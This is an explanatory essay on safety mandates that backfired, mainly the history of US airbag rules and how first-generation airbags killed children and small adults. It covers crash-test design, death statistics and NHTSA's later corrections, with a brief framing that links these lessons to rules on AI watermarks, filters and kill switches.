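# Mandated safety devices that caused harm, and what they mean for AI rules

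## What a safety mandate is and how it can cause harm

US law requires frontal airbags in every new car. By the start of 2009, they had saved an estimated 28,244 people and killed 296, most of them children, in minor to moderate crashes that the victims would probably have survived without airbags. These figures are from *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009), a report by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets American vehicle safety standards.

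A safety mandate is a legal duty to fit a safety device or meet a safety requirement. On the whole, safety mandates have done far more good than harm. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the agency's standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener applied "iatrogenic", the medical word for injuries caused by treatment, to the side effects of regulation. He still thought it "almost sure" that three decades of American risk regulation had helped more than they had hurt, though he conceded that nobody can check by rerunning the period without the rules.

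Mandates can cover software as well as hardware. Laws now require, or may soon require, three safeguards for AI systems. A watermark is a hidden signal in AI-generated content that a machine can detect. A content filter blocks, changes or redirects an AI system's inputs or outputs. A kill switch stops an AI system in an emergency.

### Design standards and performance standards

A design standard specifies the device or material a manufacturer must use, while a performance standard specifies the result and lets the manufacturer choose how to achieve it. Coglianese and Nash (2003), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, a summary of a Harvard workshop of regulators and researchers, treat the two as ends of a spectrum. For example, a railroad has much more discretion under a rule to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard than under a rule to keep them at least three feet from the track.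 US airbag rules moved toward the design end of this spectrum. A 1984 rule required automatic protection, which either an airbag or an automatic seat belt could provide, and in 1991 Congress passed an act that specifically required airbags (NHTSA, *Special Crash Investigations*, 2010).

Performance standards need a way to check whether a product achieves the required result. An inspector can meter a smokestack's emissions all year, but most safety devices act only in rare events. Regulators therefore rely on a certification test that a product must pass before anyone may sell it. The Mercatus Center (1998), a research centre that commented on the airbag rules, described one such test, which simulated a 30 mph crash into a rigid barrier with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man.

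An invented example shows how a test of this kind can push every manufacturer to the same design. Suppose that a government, to prevent house fires, requires every portable heater to switch itself off within three seconds of falling over. The rule does not specify a mechanism. The test laboratory stands each heater on a bare steel floor, tips it over and times how long it takes to switch off. A spring-loaded button under the base, which costs 40 cents, is enough to pass. The heater's weight holds the button in, and when the heater falls, the button pops out and cuts the current. An electronic tilt sensor would also pass, but it costs three dollars, and a firm that used one would have to charge more than its rivals for a heater with the same certificate. Within two years every new heater has the button, and they all share a weakness, because thick carpet is too soft to hold the button in.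 Heaters on thick carpet keep cutting out, so their owners tape the buttons down, and a taped heater stays on when it falls.

Price limited firms' choice of device in that example, but a rule's wording can also limit it. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, observed that regulators sometimes write performance specifications that only "a machine of a certain design" could meet. Cary Coglianese, who quotes this remark in work with Nash, has since described the way firms respond to performance tests more generally as "teaching to the test". *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, his 2017 article in The Regulatory Review, argues that firms will naturally pass a test in whatever way suits them best, and that this is a problem only when the test doesn't match the law's purpose.

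None of this makes design standards the better choice. The workshop participants thought design standards might suit cases where the stakes are high and regulators already know that an existing technology works well, but regulators don't yet know that about a new safety device. A design standard can also be what some participants called a "fig leaf", because nobody may ever have measured how well the required device performs. Coglianese and Nash searched for systematic studies comparing design and performance standards and found none. Fourteen years later, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) still called the case for performance standards largely theoretical.

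### Four ways a required device does harm

A required device can injure people the test did not represent. It can fail as it ages or when it is mass-produced. It can work well by itself but endanger the larger system, or protect against one danger but create another.

The airbag deaths are mainly a matter of who was in the test. Manufacturers built airbags to protect a dummy the size of an average man, and some children and small adults died. Ricardo Martinez, the physician who headed NHTSA from 1994 to 1999, compared the force of inflation to the dose of a drug, which may suit an adult and harm a child. The usual method of forecasting a rule's benefits makes such harm hard to see in advance. Aiken and Brumbaugh, in *Assessing Risk, Effectiveness, and Benefits in Transportation Regulation* (2023), give the formula that NHTSA uses:

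Benefits = target population × effectiveness × willingness to pay

The target population is the number of people the hazard has killed or injured in past crashes. Effectiveness is the share of those deaths and injuries that the device would prevent, which engineers estimate from simulations, crash data and dummies. Multiplying the two gives the forecast benefit, which willingness to pay converts into money. If a hazard kills 1,000 people a year and a device is 20 percent effective, the forecast is 200 lives saved a year. The forecast can account for deaths the device causes only through a lower effectiveness rate, and engineers can lower that rate only for harms that their dummies or data reveal. Aiken and Brumbaugh argue more generally that a method that starts by counting past deaths handles new risks badly, because those risks have not yet killed anyone.

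A certification test can also miss flaws that are rare or that develop with age, because it examines a small number of new units. If one unit in 10,000 has a fatal flaw, a laboratory that tests 50 has about a half-percent chance of testing a flawed one, but a fleet of ten million cars will contain about a thousand. Testing more new units would help find rare flaws, but it would not show how ten summers of heat affect the part. Coglianese and Nash mention fire-suppression devices that experts predicted would be safe in a building as it first stood, before it deteriorated or its owners put it to another use. Among cars, the deadliest example is the airbag inflators made by the Japanese company Takata, some of which exploded as they aged.

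Some devices pass every test of a single unit but cause harm when many are in use. Levees are an old example, and Wiener cites the worry that walls and dams against floods may make the floods worse. Automatic shut-offs on solar installations can also cause this kind of harm. An installation that disconnects itself when the grid's frequency strays too far protects its surroundings, and losing one barely affects the grid. But when a rule has given hundreds of thousands of installations the same threshold, they can all disconnect at once and deepen the disturbance that set them off, which no test of a single unit can show.

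Child-resistant packaging shows how a safety mandate can replace one danger with another. US regulators required medicines and hazardous household products to come in containers that children could not easily open, but many adults could not open them either. Some adults who did get an aspirin bottle open left it open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning. Coglianese, who describes the case in The Regulatory Review, says regulators took years to write a standard that also required containers to be accessible to adults. Flame retardants in fabric and foam raise the same kind of problem when they are toxic.

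### Risk trade-offs

A risk trade-off is a case in which reducing one danger creates or increases another. The standard treatment is *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The danger a rule is meant to reduce is called the target risk, and the danger it adds is called the countervailing risk.

The two editors drew the problem as a graph. One axis measures protection against the target risk, the other measures protection against the countervailing risk, and a curve shows the best combinations that present technology and budgets allow. Wiener uses airbags as an example. Making them inflate less forcefully moves the design along the curve, sparing some children but, he assumed, saving fewer adults. Only crash data could show whether that assumption was right. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat would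 push the whole curve outward and protect both groups better. Wiener calls such an outcome "risk-superior". These outcomes account for much of the theory's practical interest, because a regulator who sees only the existing curve will argue about which group to favour when better engineering might help both.

Until better engineering arrives, someone has to choose a trade-off between the risks. Wiener rejects "do no harm" as a rule for regulators because it would forbid nearly every useful intervention, but he also thinks they shouldn't ignore side effects. He wants regulators to maximise the fall in the target risk minus the rise in the countervailing risk, while keeping down the combined burden of studying side effects and missing them. He thinks they fall short of this mostly because governments divide responsibility for risks among agencies, so the agency responsible for fires isn't responsible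 for cancers.

Wiener knew that a list of trade-offs can also be used to argue against any rule at all. He offered his examples to show how common such trade-offs are, without vouching for each one, and wrote that some of the claims were no doubt exaggerated. For instance, removing asbestos exposes workers to injury, but they would have faced some risk in any other job, so only the difference between the two risks should be counted.

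### The Collingridge dilemma

Ideally a regulator would learn the countervailing risks before writing the rule. David Collingridge, an early researcher on the social control of technology, explained in 1980 why this is so hard, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it, and once the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes the later difficulty to the people and institutions that have by then adjusted to the technology and want it to continue.

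Mandates make the dilemma worse. A legislature that requires a new device has little evidence about it, and within a few years every new product of that kind has the device. By then, suppliers have built factories to make it and laboratories have bought equipment to test it. The result can be lock-in, where a design stays in use after its faults are known because rules, installed products or contracts depend on it. A new rule normally applies only to new cars, so older cars with the device stay on the road.

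Waiting also causes deaths, however. Suppose that a device would save 1,000 people a year and kill ten. If a government holds it back for a five-year trial, 4,950 more people die, after subtracting those the device would have killed. Even if the trial leads to a perfect redesign, the new version saves only ten more people a year. On those numbers, the government should require the device at once and monitor it closely. The answer changes if the device saves few people, or if a fault in it could make a whole system fail in one day. A legislature often does not know which of these cases applies.

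The dilemma is also less absolute than its name suggests. NHTSA confirmed the first death from an airbag in 1991, and it had confirmed only one for 2008. The agency and the industry regained control, though slowly and after people had died, as Collingridge would have predicted. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring technologies that let people correct mistakes, and this advice applies directly to writing a mandate.

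### The maker's fault, and the population's gain

When a required device hurts someone, the mandate may not be to blame. It helps to ask whether the harm would have happened even if every manufacturer had obeyed the rule in good faith. The early airbags would still have caused harm, because the manufacturers met the test but the test used the wrong range of bodies. Good faith would have prevented the harm from Volkswagen's diesel cars. Their onboard computers apparently detected laboratory equipment, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2015) compares the two cases and adds that regulators caught Volkswagen only because a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road. In both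 cases the regulator had a test result but knew too little about what happened outside the laboratory.

In many cases, both the manufacturer and the mandate contribute to the harm. The firm that made a defective part is at fault for the defect, but a mandate can determine how many millions of people are exposed to it. Wiener's comparison with medicine gives some reason to examine the rule before looking for someone to blame. In a Harvard study of more than 30,000 patient records from New York hospitals, 72.3 percent of the injuries caused by treatment involved no error by a physician. Wiener blamed the way hospitals divide up care and fail to share information. The percentage itself does not apply to carmakers, because hospitals work differently.

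Harm to individuals is also different from net harm to the population. Airbags saved 28,244 lives and caused 296 deaths, a net gain of almost 28,000 lives, so they did more good than harm. But some of the dead were children, killed by a device that the government had promoted for their protection. Public debate handles this badly, partly because the people killed are more visible than the people saved. Graham, in *Saving Lives Through Administrative Law and Economics* (2008), uses the term "statistical lives" for people whom a rule saves and whose names nobody may ever know. NHTSA's investigators, by contrast, opened a numbered file on each person an airbag killed, recording their age, height and weight.

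A national total can also hide much worse results for one group. Wiener cites NHTSA's figures from early 1997, when driver's-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, or about 79 saved for each death. Passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, or about five saved for each death. For both seats combined, the figure was about 33 saved for each death.

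## First-generation airbags and the deaths of children and small adults

First-generation airbags, the frontal airbags common in American cars before the 1998 model year, had their worst record on the passenger side, where children sat. Carmakers built them to inflate fast and hard, largely because the cars had to pass a crash test with unbelted dummies. Most Americans didn't wear seat belts when regulators wrote that test, and regulators liked airbags because they would protect people who refused to buckle up.

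### From the seat-belt interlock to the airbag requirement

In July 1969 the US government published its first notice about airbags. New cars already had seat belts, but few people used them, so regulators wanted automatic restraints, which protect people in a frontal crash without any action by them. In 1971 they amended Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208 to require such restraints in every car from the 1976 model year. Chrysler challenged the rule in court. The judges upheld the basic requirement but told NHTSA to specify its test dummy more precisely, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), a later rule with an appendix on the standard's history.

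Ford had meanwhile asked for permission to fit a cheaper device, an ignition interlock, which prevents a car from starting until the people in front fasten their belts. New cars had one in the 1974 model year, and buyers hated it. Abeles (2004), in *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*, describes owners disconnecting the wires and the House of Representatives voting by a large margin to end the requirement. Congress then barred any safety standard from requiring, or even permitting, an interlock or a continuous buzzer. That removed a cheap way of getting people to wear belts and left regulators looking for devices that worked without the public's cooperation.

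Policy then changed with almost every administration. Early in 1977 the Department of Transportation arranged for carmakers to sell 500,000 cars with automatic restraints, mostly airbags, as a field test. Within months it dropped the test and ordered automatic restraints for all cars, starting with the 1983 models. In 1981 NHTSA rescinded that order. Carmakers planned to comply by installing automatic belts that owners could detach, so the agency said it could no longer conclude that the order would bring more than minimal safety benefits.

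Insurers sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The opinion opens with the 46,300 Americans who died in motor accidents in 1982. The justices held that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily because, if detachable belts were useless, it should have considered forbidding them or requiring airbags before it gave up on the whole rule. They also accused the industry of waging "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

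Elizabeth Dole, then Secretary of Transportation, issued the replacement in July 1984. The rule accepted either automatic belts or airbags, and covered 10 percent of each manufacturer's 1987 cars, rising in steps to all cars by the 1990 model year. A car with an airbag earned extra credit toward the quota. Dole declined to require airbags because she thought automatic belts were likely to be more cost-effective, feared a public backlash against an unfamiliar device, and worried that an airbags-only rule would stifle other inventions.

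Many manufacturers started with automatic belts, which buyers disliked almost as much as the interlock. Then Chrysler made driver airbags standard in its 1990 cars, and airbags became a selling point. Abeles reports that Detroit's three big carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. He thinks the spread of airbags was already almost certain by December 1991, when Congress required them for the driver and front passenger. The Act covered all cars built from September 1997 and all light trucks built from September 1998. It made airbags mandatory, but their force owed more to the older crash test.

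### How the crash test led to forceful airbags

Until March 1997, a car with airbags had to pass Standard 208's 30 mph barrier test twice, once with belted average-male dummies in the front seats and once with unbelted ones. Each dummy's readings had to stay within injury limits, such as a chest acceleration of 60 g (60 times the acceleration of gravity). Testing without belts was reasonable when regulators chose it, because only 14 percent of drivers wore seat belts in 1983, by NHTSA's figures.

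In the unbelted test, the sensors, the inflator (the canister that supplies the gas) and the bag had less than 50 milliseconds altogether to work. Kahane (2006) explains the timing in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, a technical report for NHTSA. The bumper stops at once, but the front of the car takes time to crumple, so for about 50 milliseconds the cabin carries on at close to 30 mph and the dummy stays in its seat. Over the next 50 to 75 milliseconds the cabin comes to a stop, but an unbelted dummy keeps going at nearly 30 mph toward the steering wheel or the dashboard. To be useful, the bag must be full before the dummy begins to leave the seat.

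The bag also has a lot of energy to absorb. A moving body has kinetic energy of

E = ½ × mass × speed²

which for a 75-kilogram man at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) comes to about 6,700 joules. A seat belt takes up much of that. Without one, the bag has to do far more of the work, and it needs enough gas to keep a large man's chest from flattening it and hitting the steering wheel behind. Putting more gas into a bag in the same few milliseconds means higher pressure and faster-moving fabric.

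Smaller cars, which became common after 1973, made the problem harder. They have less metal to crumple, so they stop more abruptly and the bag must inflate even sooner. Most inflators of the period also had only one setting. A bag powerful enough to restrain an unbelted man in a 30 mph barrier crash inflated with the same force in a minor collision, and some of the deaths happened in places like parking lots.

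Wetmore (2005), in *Monitoring Air Bag Performance*, a paper on teaching engineers about the social side of their work, instead blames the New Car Assessment Program, the high-speed tests behind the government's star ratings. Those tests also used adult male dummies, but the dummies wore belts, so the tests required less of the airbag. Kahane's explanation also fits better with later events. When NHTSA relaxed the unbelted test, most manufacturers promptly reduced the gas output of their airbags.

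NHTSA's stronger objection is that Standard 208 was a performance standard and never specified how hard a bag should inflate. Manufacturers could have set the bag further back in the steering wheel, changed how it folded, tethered it, or used an inflator with two levels of power. Airbag force varied so much between models that some bags from before the 1998 redesign were weaker than some from after it, so the test left room for gentler designs. But Ford told regulators in 1995 that passing the unbelted test with a less aggressive bag would be impossible or quite difficult using foreseeable technology. And a company that spent money on protecting children got no credit for it in certification, because the test used no child dummy and placed no dummy close to the bag.

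### How the bags killed

An out-of-position occupant is someone very close to the airbag when it starts to inflate. The danger zone extends only two or three inches from the cover, and a person inside it can suffer two kinds of injury.

An inflating airbag can injure someone close to it in two ways. Engineers call the first the punch-out effect. When inflation starts, the bag is still folded behind its cover, and the gas pushes hardest then because it has to break the cover open. If someone's chest or chin is against the cover, the gas drives the cover into their body. The second, the membrane effect, comes a few milliseconds later, when the bag is out but not yet full. The fabric wraps around the head, neck or chest, then snaps toward its fully inflated shape and forces the body out of the way. Children died of head and neck injuries, while adults also died of chest injuries.

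People could easily end up in that zone, particularly children. Hard braking before a crash slows a car at up to 1 g, which pulls each person forward with a force up to their own weight. Adults can brace their feet on the floor, but a small child on the front seat usually can't, and without a belt slides or falls against the dashboard just before the airbag comes out of it. Some drivers under five feet tall sat within ten inches of the steering wheel to reach the pedals, so even a small movement forward could bring them too close to the airbag.

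Babies in rear-facing child seats could be hurt by the airbag without moving, since the seat held their heads next to the dashboard. The injury could be hard to spot. In *Air Bag Induced Injury Mechanisms for Infants in Rear Facing Child Restraints*, Augenstein, Perdeck and colleagues describe a baby who showed no sign of injury at the scene and whose child seat had been neither damaged nor moved by the crash. The airbag had pressed down directly on the baby's head, and the baby died of brain injuries 24 hours later.

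### What people knew, and when

Specialists already knew of these dangers. *Airbag Effects on the Out-of-Position Child*, by Patrick and Nyquist, appeared in 1972, and a paper on a standing child followed in 1974. General Motors sold as many as 10,000 cars with optional airbags in the mid-1970s, and the airbags killed two people. One was an unbelted driver whose body blocked the airbag cover, so that both punch-out and membrane forces acted on it. The other was an unbelted child who slid forward as the car braked before the crash. These two deaths involved most of the causes that investigators would find again twenty years later.

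NHTSA nevertheless concluded in 1980 that airbags would give small children "substantial crash protection". Kahane says analyses from that time encouraged optimism about nearly every group except infants.

The field test that the government abandoned in 1977 might have reduced this optimism, though probably not by much. From 1990 to 1997, first-generation airbags killed 65 children in 73.3 million vehicle-years (one vehicle on the road for one year), or about one child per 1.1 million vehicle-years. At that rate, airbags in 500,000 cars would have killed one or two children in three years. The number could have been higher in the 1970s, when fewer people wore belts. But even a trial that large could easily have ended with too few deaths to change anyone's mind.

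Possible remedies were also known early. In 1981 Minicars, an NHTSA contractor, reported successful tests of two-stage inflators meant to avoid injuring out-of-position children. The government's 1984 analysis listed such inflators, along with sensors for a passenger's size or position. Dole's department admitted that it could not promise airbags "will never cause injury or death to a child", and cited the lack of experience with these remedies as one reason for not requiring airbags. The rule allowed manufacturers to use the remedies but gave them no incentive to do so. In 1987 Ford won a delay for passenger airbags partly by citing the danger to standing children, a problem it expected to solve in the extra time.

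NHTSA, insurers and carmakers all monitored airbags once they were on the road, and for minor injuries this worked quickly. Wetmore cites an NHTSA estimate that airbags injured 25,000 people between 1988 and 1991, 96 percent of them slightly. Gas escaping through vents at the sides of the bag burned some drivers' forearms, and by 1991 most companies had moved the vents to the top.

Deaths were far rarer, and the response to them was slower. In autumn 1991, NHTSA engineers in Ohio crashed a car with a rear-facing infant seat in front of a passenger airbag, and the airbag threw the seat into the back of the car. The agency warned parents that year not to use rear-facing seats in front of airbags. It confirmed the first death of a child in 1993.

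Carmakers pushed for a stronger airbag warning than their regulator adopted. They wanted a label in every car, but none would add one alone for fear of losing customers to competitors without labels. In February 1992 their trade association asked NHTSA to make labels compulsory. The agency, worried about frightening people, drafted a list of instructions that didn't mention injury. The Detroit companies proposed a blunter warning that an inflating bag could seriously injure a child in a rear-facing seat. NHTSA kept its own text and put "CAUTION, TO AVOID SERIOUS INJURY" above it.

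Official advice about older children stayed reassuring. In 1993 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that all children should travel in the back, but that a forward-facing child seat could go in front of an airbag if the child was old and heavy enough for that seat. In May 1995 NHTSA was still telling the public that airbags offered "excellent supplemental protection" to most children. Five months later, after several deaths, it extended its warning to older children and unbelted adults. Augenstein and colleagues judged the 1995 and 1996 warnings about rear-facing seats inaccurate, incomplete and inadequate.

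### Counting the deaths

NHTSA's Special Crash Investigations program counts a death as caused by an airbag if two conditions hold. Medical records and the state of the car's interior must show that contact with the bag was fatal, and the crash must have been otherwise survivable, which usually means that the car's speed changed by less than 25 mph. The count therefore leaves out severe crashes, even if the bag made someone's injuries worse. It rose as follows:

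| Date of count | Children | Drivers | Adult passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | 13 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 November 1996 | 31 | 19 | 1 | 51 |
| 1 April 2000 | 92 | 60 | 6 | 158 |
| End of 2005 | 166 | 85 | 13 | 264 |

Another 38 deaths were still under investigation in April 2000. Of the 296 people killed by the start of 2009, nearly 90 percent died in vehicles built before the 1998 model year. A more recent history puts the toll at 320 or more. These totals grew partly because more cars had airbags, so they are a poor measure of how dangerous a single airbag was.

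Kahane calculated what share of deaths the airbags had caused. For vehicles from model years 1989 to 1997, he counted everyone who died in a frontal crash between 1990 and 2003 in a seat with an airbag, and compared this with the number whom the airbag had killed in an otherwise survivable crash.

| Person | Deaths caused by airbags | All deaths in frontal crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child under 1 | 27 | 42 | 64% |
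| Child aged 1–5 | 80 | 158 | 51% |
| Child aged 6–10 | 37 | 117 | 32% |
| Child aged 11–12 | 2 | 34 | 6% |
| All children aged 0–12 | 146 | 351 | 42% |
| Passenger aged 13 or over | 9 | 3,899 | 0.23% |
| Driver | 78 | 29,361 | 0.27% |

The difference between children and adults is very large, though the driver figure may be a little low. NHTSA reviewed every child passenger's death in its national database for signs of an airbag injury but did not search as thoroughly for adult cases. The undercount would have to be huge to bring the two groups close together.

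Among drivers, the share of frontal-crash deaths caused by airbags fell sharply with height, from 0.9 percent for those up to 5 feet 3 inches tall to less than 0.1 percent for those between 5 feet 10 and 6 feet. Airbags killed no driver over 6 feet. The share was 3.9 percent among unbelted women aged 70 or older and no taller than about 5 feet 3, the most vulnerable drivers Kahane could identify. That is still lower than the share for children aged 11 and 12.

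### Lives saved, and the 1984 forecast

To estimate the lives saved, NHTSA compares death rates in cars with and without airbags. It found that a driver airbag cuts the risk of death by 31 percent in directly frontal crashes and by 11 percent across crashes of all kinds. In simplified form, the estimate is then

lives saved = deaths in cars with airbags × e ÷ (1 − e)

where e is the reduction in risk. If 10,000 drivers die in cars with airbags and e is 0.11, about 1,236 more would have died without them.

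Estimated this way, airbags had saved 5,303 people by March 2000, of whom 4,496 were drivers and 807 were front passengers. They had killed 60 drivers and 98 front passengers. The number saved each year kept rising as older cars left the road. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) gives a figure of 2,790 for 2017.

But that figure covers only people aged 13 and over, as does Kahane's estimate of 16,905 lives saved by the end of 2004. Most of the people killed by airbags were younger. The national totals therefore mostly weigh adults and teenagers saved against children killed, and among children alone, airbags killed more than they saved. NHTSA found in a 1996 statistical analysis that passenger airbags raised the overall risk of death for children up to about age ten. Wetmore cites an estimate from the spring of 1997 that airbags killed 3.5 children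 for every one they saved.

Delay also did harm. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court cited an estimate that automatic restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. TLPJ, a group of trial lawyers, later quoted that figure against carmakers in court. Economists mostly agreed that waiting left the country worse off. *Cost-Benefit Analyses of Passive Restraints*, part of a 1982 background paper, reviewed their studies and found an "impressive case" for a compulsory rule. The case was stronger for automatic belts than for airbags, which cost much more. One study's estimates for airbags ranged from a net gain of $6.6 billion to a net loss of $4.9 billion, depending on the assumptions.

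Governments seldom check whether forecasts of a safety rule's benefits and costs came true. Thompson, Segui‐Gomez and Graham (2002) did so for airbags in *Validating Benefit and Cost Estimates*. They first put 1997 data into the government's 1984 model, but the model no longer worked. They then put the 1984 assumptions into a 1997 cost-effectiveness model, which otherwise used data from real crashes and the cost of airbags that engineers had taken apart. Comparing the two sets of results showed how far off the original assumptions had been.

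Airbags were less cost-effective than the 1984 figures implied, though still a reasonable investment. The three biggest mistakes were overestimating how well airbags work, overestimating how many people would be killed or injured without them, and underestimating how many would wear ordinary seat belts. All three made the rule look better than it was, whereas supporters of regulation often complain of bias in the other direction.

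The growth in belt use probably explains much of the gap between early hopes for airbags and later results, because an airbag adds less protection for someone already wearing a belt. In 2000 NHTSA calculated that airbags in every car and light truck would save more than 3,200 people a year if belt use stayed at 67 percent, but about 2,400 if it reached 85 percent. By 2017 seat belts were saving nearly 15,000 people a year, more than five times as many as airbags.

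The children's deaths are not among the three main errors. A few dozen deaths barely change the result of a national cost-benefit analysis, so an analyst in 1984 could have estimated every large number correctly and still approved the same airbag.

### Were the missing belts to blame?

More than 80 percent of the people whom airbags killed were unbelted or improperly restrained. One could argue that parents and drivers were therefore at fault, and that the design was sound for anyone who used it properly. The CDC's *Child Passenger Safety Awareness Week* (1997) reported that airbags had killed 35 children by the end of January 1997, whereas hundreds of children under five died every year because they were not in a child seat or the seat was used incorrectly.

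Kahane's data give this argument some support. Among children aged 1 to 5 who died in frontal crashes, airbags killed 64 percent of those who were unrestrained and about 32 percent of those in belts or child seats. Among children aged 6 to 10, the figures were 47 and 20 percent. Restraints helped a great deal, but many restrained children still died, often with the shoulder belt in the wrong place.

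For babies the pattern was reversed. Investigators attributed 24 deaths of babies in child seats to airbags, and the national database had only 25 frontal-crash deaths of such babies in total. For unrestrained babies, the figures were 3 and 13. The numbers are small and the two sources don't match case for case, but the reason is clear. Doctors advised parents to use rear-facing seats, and a rear-facing seat in the front of the car put the baby's head beside the airbag. Carelessness doesn't explain all of the driver deaths either. Airbags killed 26 belted drivers in Kahane's data, and only five of them had misused their belts.

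Many parents also did not know of the danger. In a 1996 survey, 78 percent thought children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of a passenger airbag, which was understandable given what the government had been telling them.

The larger weakness in blaming the victims is that regulators had required automatic restraints because people did not wear belts. The US Department of Justice's *Geier v. American Honda*, a brief in a later lawsuit, defines such a restraint as one that works "without any action by the occupants". Unbelted people were the intended users, and airbags did protect unbelted adults well. Of the people airbags had saved by March 2000, 72 percent were not wearing belts. A designer who assumes that adults won't buckle up has to expect that many of their children won't be buckled up either. Although missing belts explain why particular children died, they don't excuse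 a certification test that represented an unbelted man in the front seat but never an unbelted child.

According to NHTSA's figures, if the government had kept passenger airbags off the market until they were safe for children, 98 people would have been spared by the spring of 2000, but 807 others would have died. The government could instead have required every new model to pass a test with a child dummy against the dashboard, which would have given manufacturers a reason to use the two-stage inflators that Minicars had tested in 1981.

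## How the airbag rule was corrected

NHTSA did not require carmakers to test airbags with child dummies until the 2004 model year. Airbags were killing children in the meantime, so the agency began with measures that could take effect sooner, mainly persuading parents to put children in the back seat and changing the crash test so that carmakers could make airbags gentler.

### Moving children to the back seat

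The October 1995 warning, which extended the official advice to older children, grew into a national campaign. In January 1996 NHTSA, the National Transportation Safety Board and the National Safety Council brought together more than 180 safety professionals. Carmakers, airbag suppliers and insurers joined the resulting coalition, whose members pledged almost $10 million, according to NHTSA. The coalition advised parents and helped states pass and enforce stronger seat-belt laws. At the time, police in most states could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for some other reason.

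In November 1996 the agency also replaced its mild sun-visor labels with ones that warned of the risk to children up to age 12 and identified the back seat as the safest place for them. New cars had these labels from February 1997, along with a temporary label on the dashboard. New rear-facing child seats had a warning where the baby's head rests, so that parents would see it easily.

By 2002 only 18 percent of parents thought that children aged eight or under could safely ride in front of an airbag, down from 78 percent in 1996. Parents may tell a survey what they think they ought to say, but crash records also show a shift away from the front seat. NHTSA looked at where 363,579 child passengers were sitting in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah. Between 1995 and 2001 the share in the front seat fell from 26 to 8 percent for children up to age three, and from 33 to 19 percent for those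 aged four to seven. For children aged 8 to 12 it fell only from 39 to 35 percent. The campaign had a great advantage over any change to the standard for new cars, because it could help children in cars already on the road.

### A crash test that gentler airbags could pass

Carmakers could quickly depower airbags by removing some of the propellant or stored gas from the inflator, but they doubted that the weaker bags would still pass the unbelted barrier test. Ford suggested lowering the test speed from 30 to 25 mph. NHTSA preferred to keep the speed and raise the limit on chest acceleration from 60 to 80 g, but the industry estimated that this would allow depowering in only 31 percent of vehicles. The standard also covered crashes at angles of up to 30 degrees, and Ford told NHTSA that nobody had yet tested or modelled depowered airbags at those angles.

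In August 1996 the American Automobile Manufacturers Association, which represented the domestic carmakers, asked for a different kind of test. Technicians would mount the car on a sled with unbelted dummies in the front seats, and the sled would slow from 30 mph without hitting anything. The car's deceleration over time, called its crash pulse, would follow a preset curve that was fairly gentle and the same for every model. In a barrier crash, the pulse varies by model because it depends on how the front of the car crumples, and a typical car of the 1990s stopped abruptly.

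The association's first version lasted 143 milliseconds. When NHTSA tried it, the agency found that a car could meet the existing injury limits with no airbag at all. The association came back in November with a harsher pulse of 125 milliseconds, which NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* defines by a formula:

a = 17.2 × sin(πt ÷ 125)

Here a is the deceleration in g and t is the time in milliseconds. The deceleration climbs to 17.2 g halfway through and then falls back to zero. The area under the curve is the speed lost:

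(2 ÷ π) × 17.2 × 9.81 × 0.125 ≈ 13.4 metres per second, or 30 mph

Kahane compares this pulse to a barrier crash in a large car of the 1970s. NHTSA later judged the sled test about as severe as a 22 mph barrier crash, which involves little more than half the energy of one at 30 mph. Even with the harsher pulse, one car met all the old limits without an airbag and another narrowly failed. The agency therefore added limits on the forces in the dummy's neck, which its test cars couldn't meet without airbags.

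The sled test was also quicker than the crash test, so a laboratory could run many more in the same time. There were no angled tests, and the airbag always fired 20 milliseconds after the deceleration began. These simplifications made it a worse test of the car, because it did not check the crash sensors or how well the car's body absorbed energy. NHTSA acknowledged most of these weaknesses and made the sled test a temporary option, due to expire in September 2001. The rule took effect on 19 March 1997, the day it was published. Manufacturers used the sled test for models making up about 70 percent of sales throughout the 1998 model year, and about 99 percent by the start of the 1999 model year.

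The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had objected that the old standard never prohibited depowered airbags. It believed NHTSA was deciding whether to let manufacturers escape the injury limits. Later tests give this objection some support. NHTSA crashed 13 redesigned models into a barrier at 30 mph with unbelted average-male dummies, and 11 met all the limits it was then proposing. The manufacturers had reduced peak pressure by an average of 13 percent, less than the 20 to 35 percent they and NHTSA had expected.

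So the old test was probably less of an obstacle than the companies had feared. But 11 out of 13 isn't enough for a manufacturer that must certify every model it sells, and these were only head-on crashes. Proving that each depowered airbag could pass the full barrier test would have taken time, and the sled test saved most of that time.

### The trade-off that NHTSA expected

Before changing the rule, NHTSA ran 89 tests of its own between April and August 1996. Its engineers put production airbags into mock-ups of the cars they came from, leaving some unmodified and depowering others by removing part of the propellant. They placed child dummies standing against the dashboard, leaning over it or sitting on the floor in front of it. They used the forces in the dummies' necks to estimate the chance of death, and concluded that depowering by 20 to 35 percent would prevent about 44 percent of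 airbag deaths among children aged 1 to 12. They made no estimate for babies in rear-facing seats because they had not tested those seats with depowered bags.

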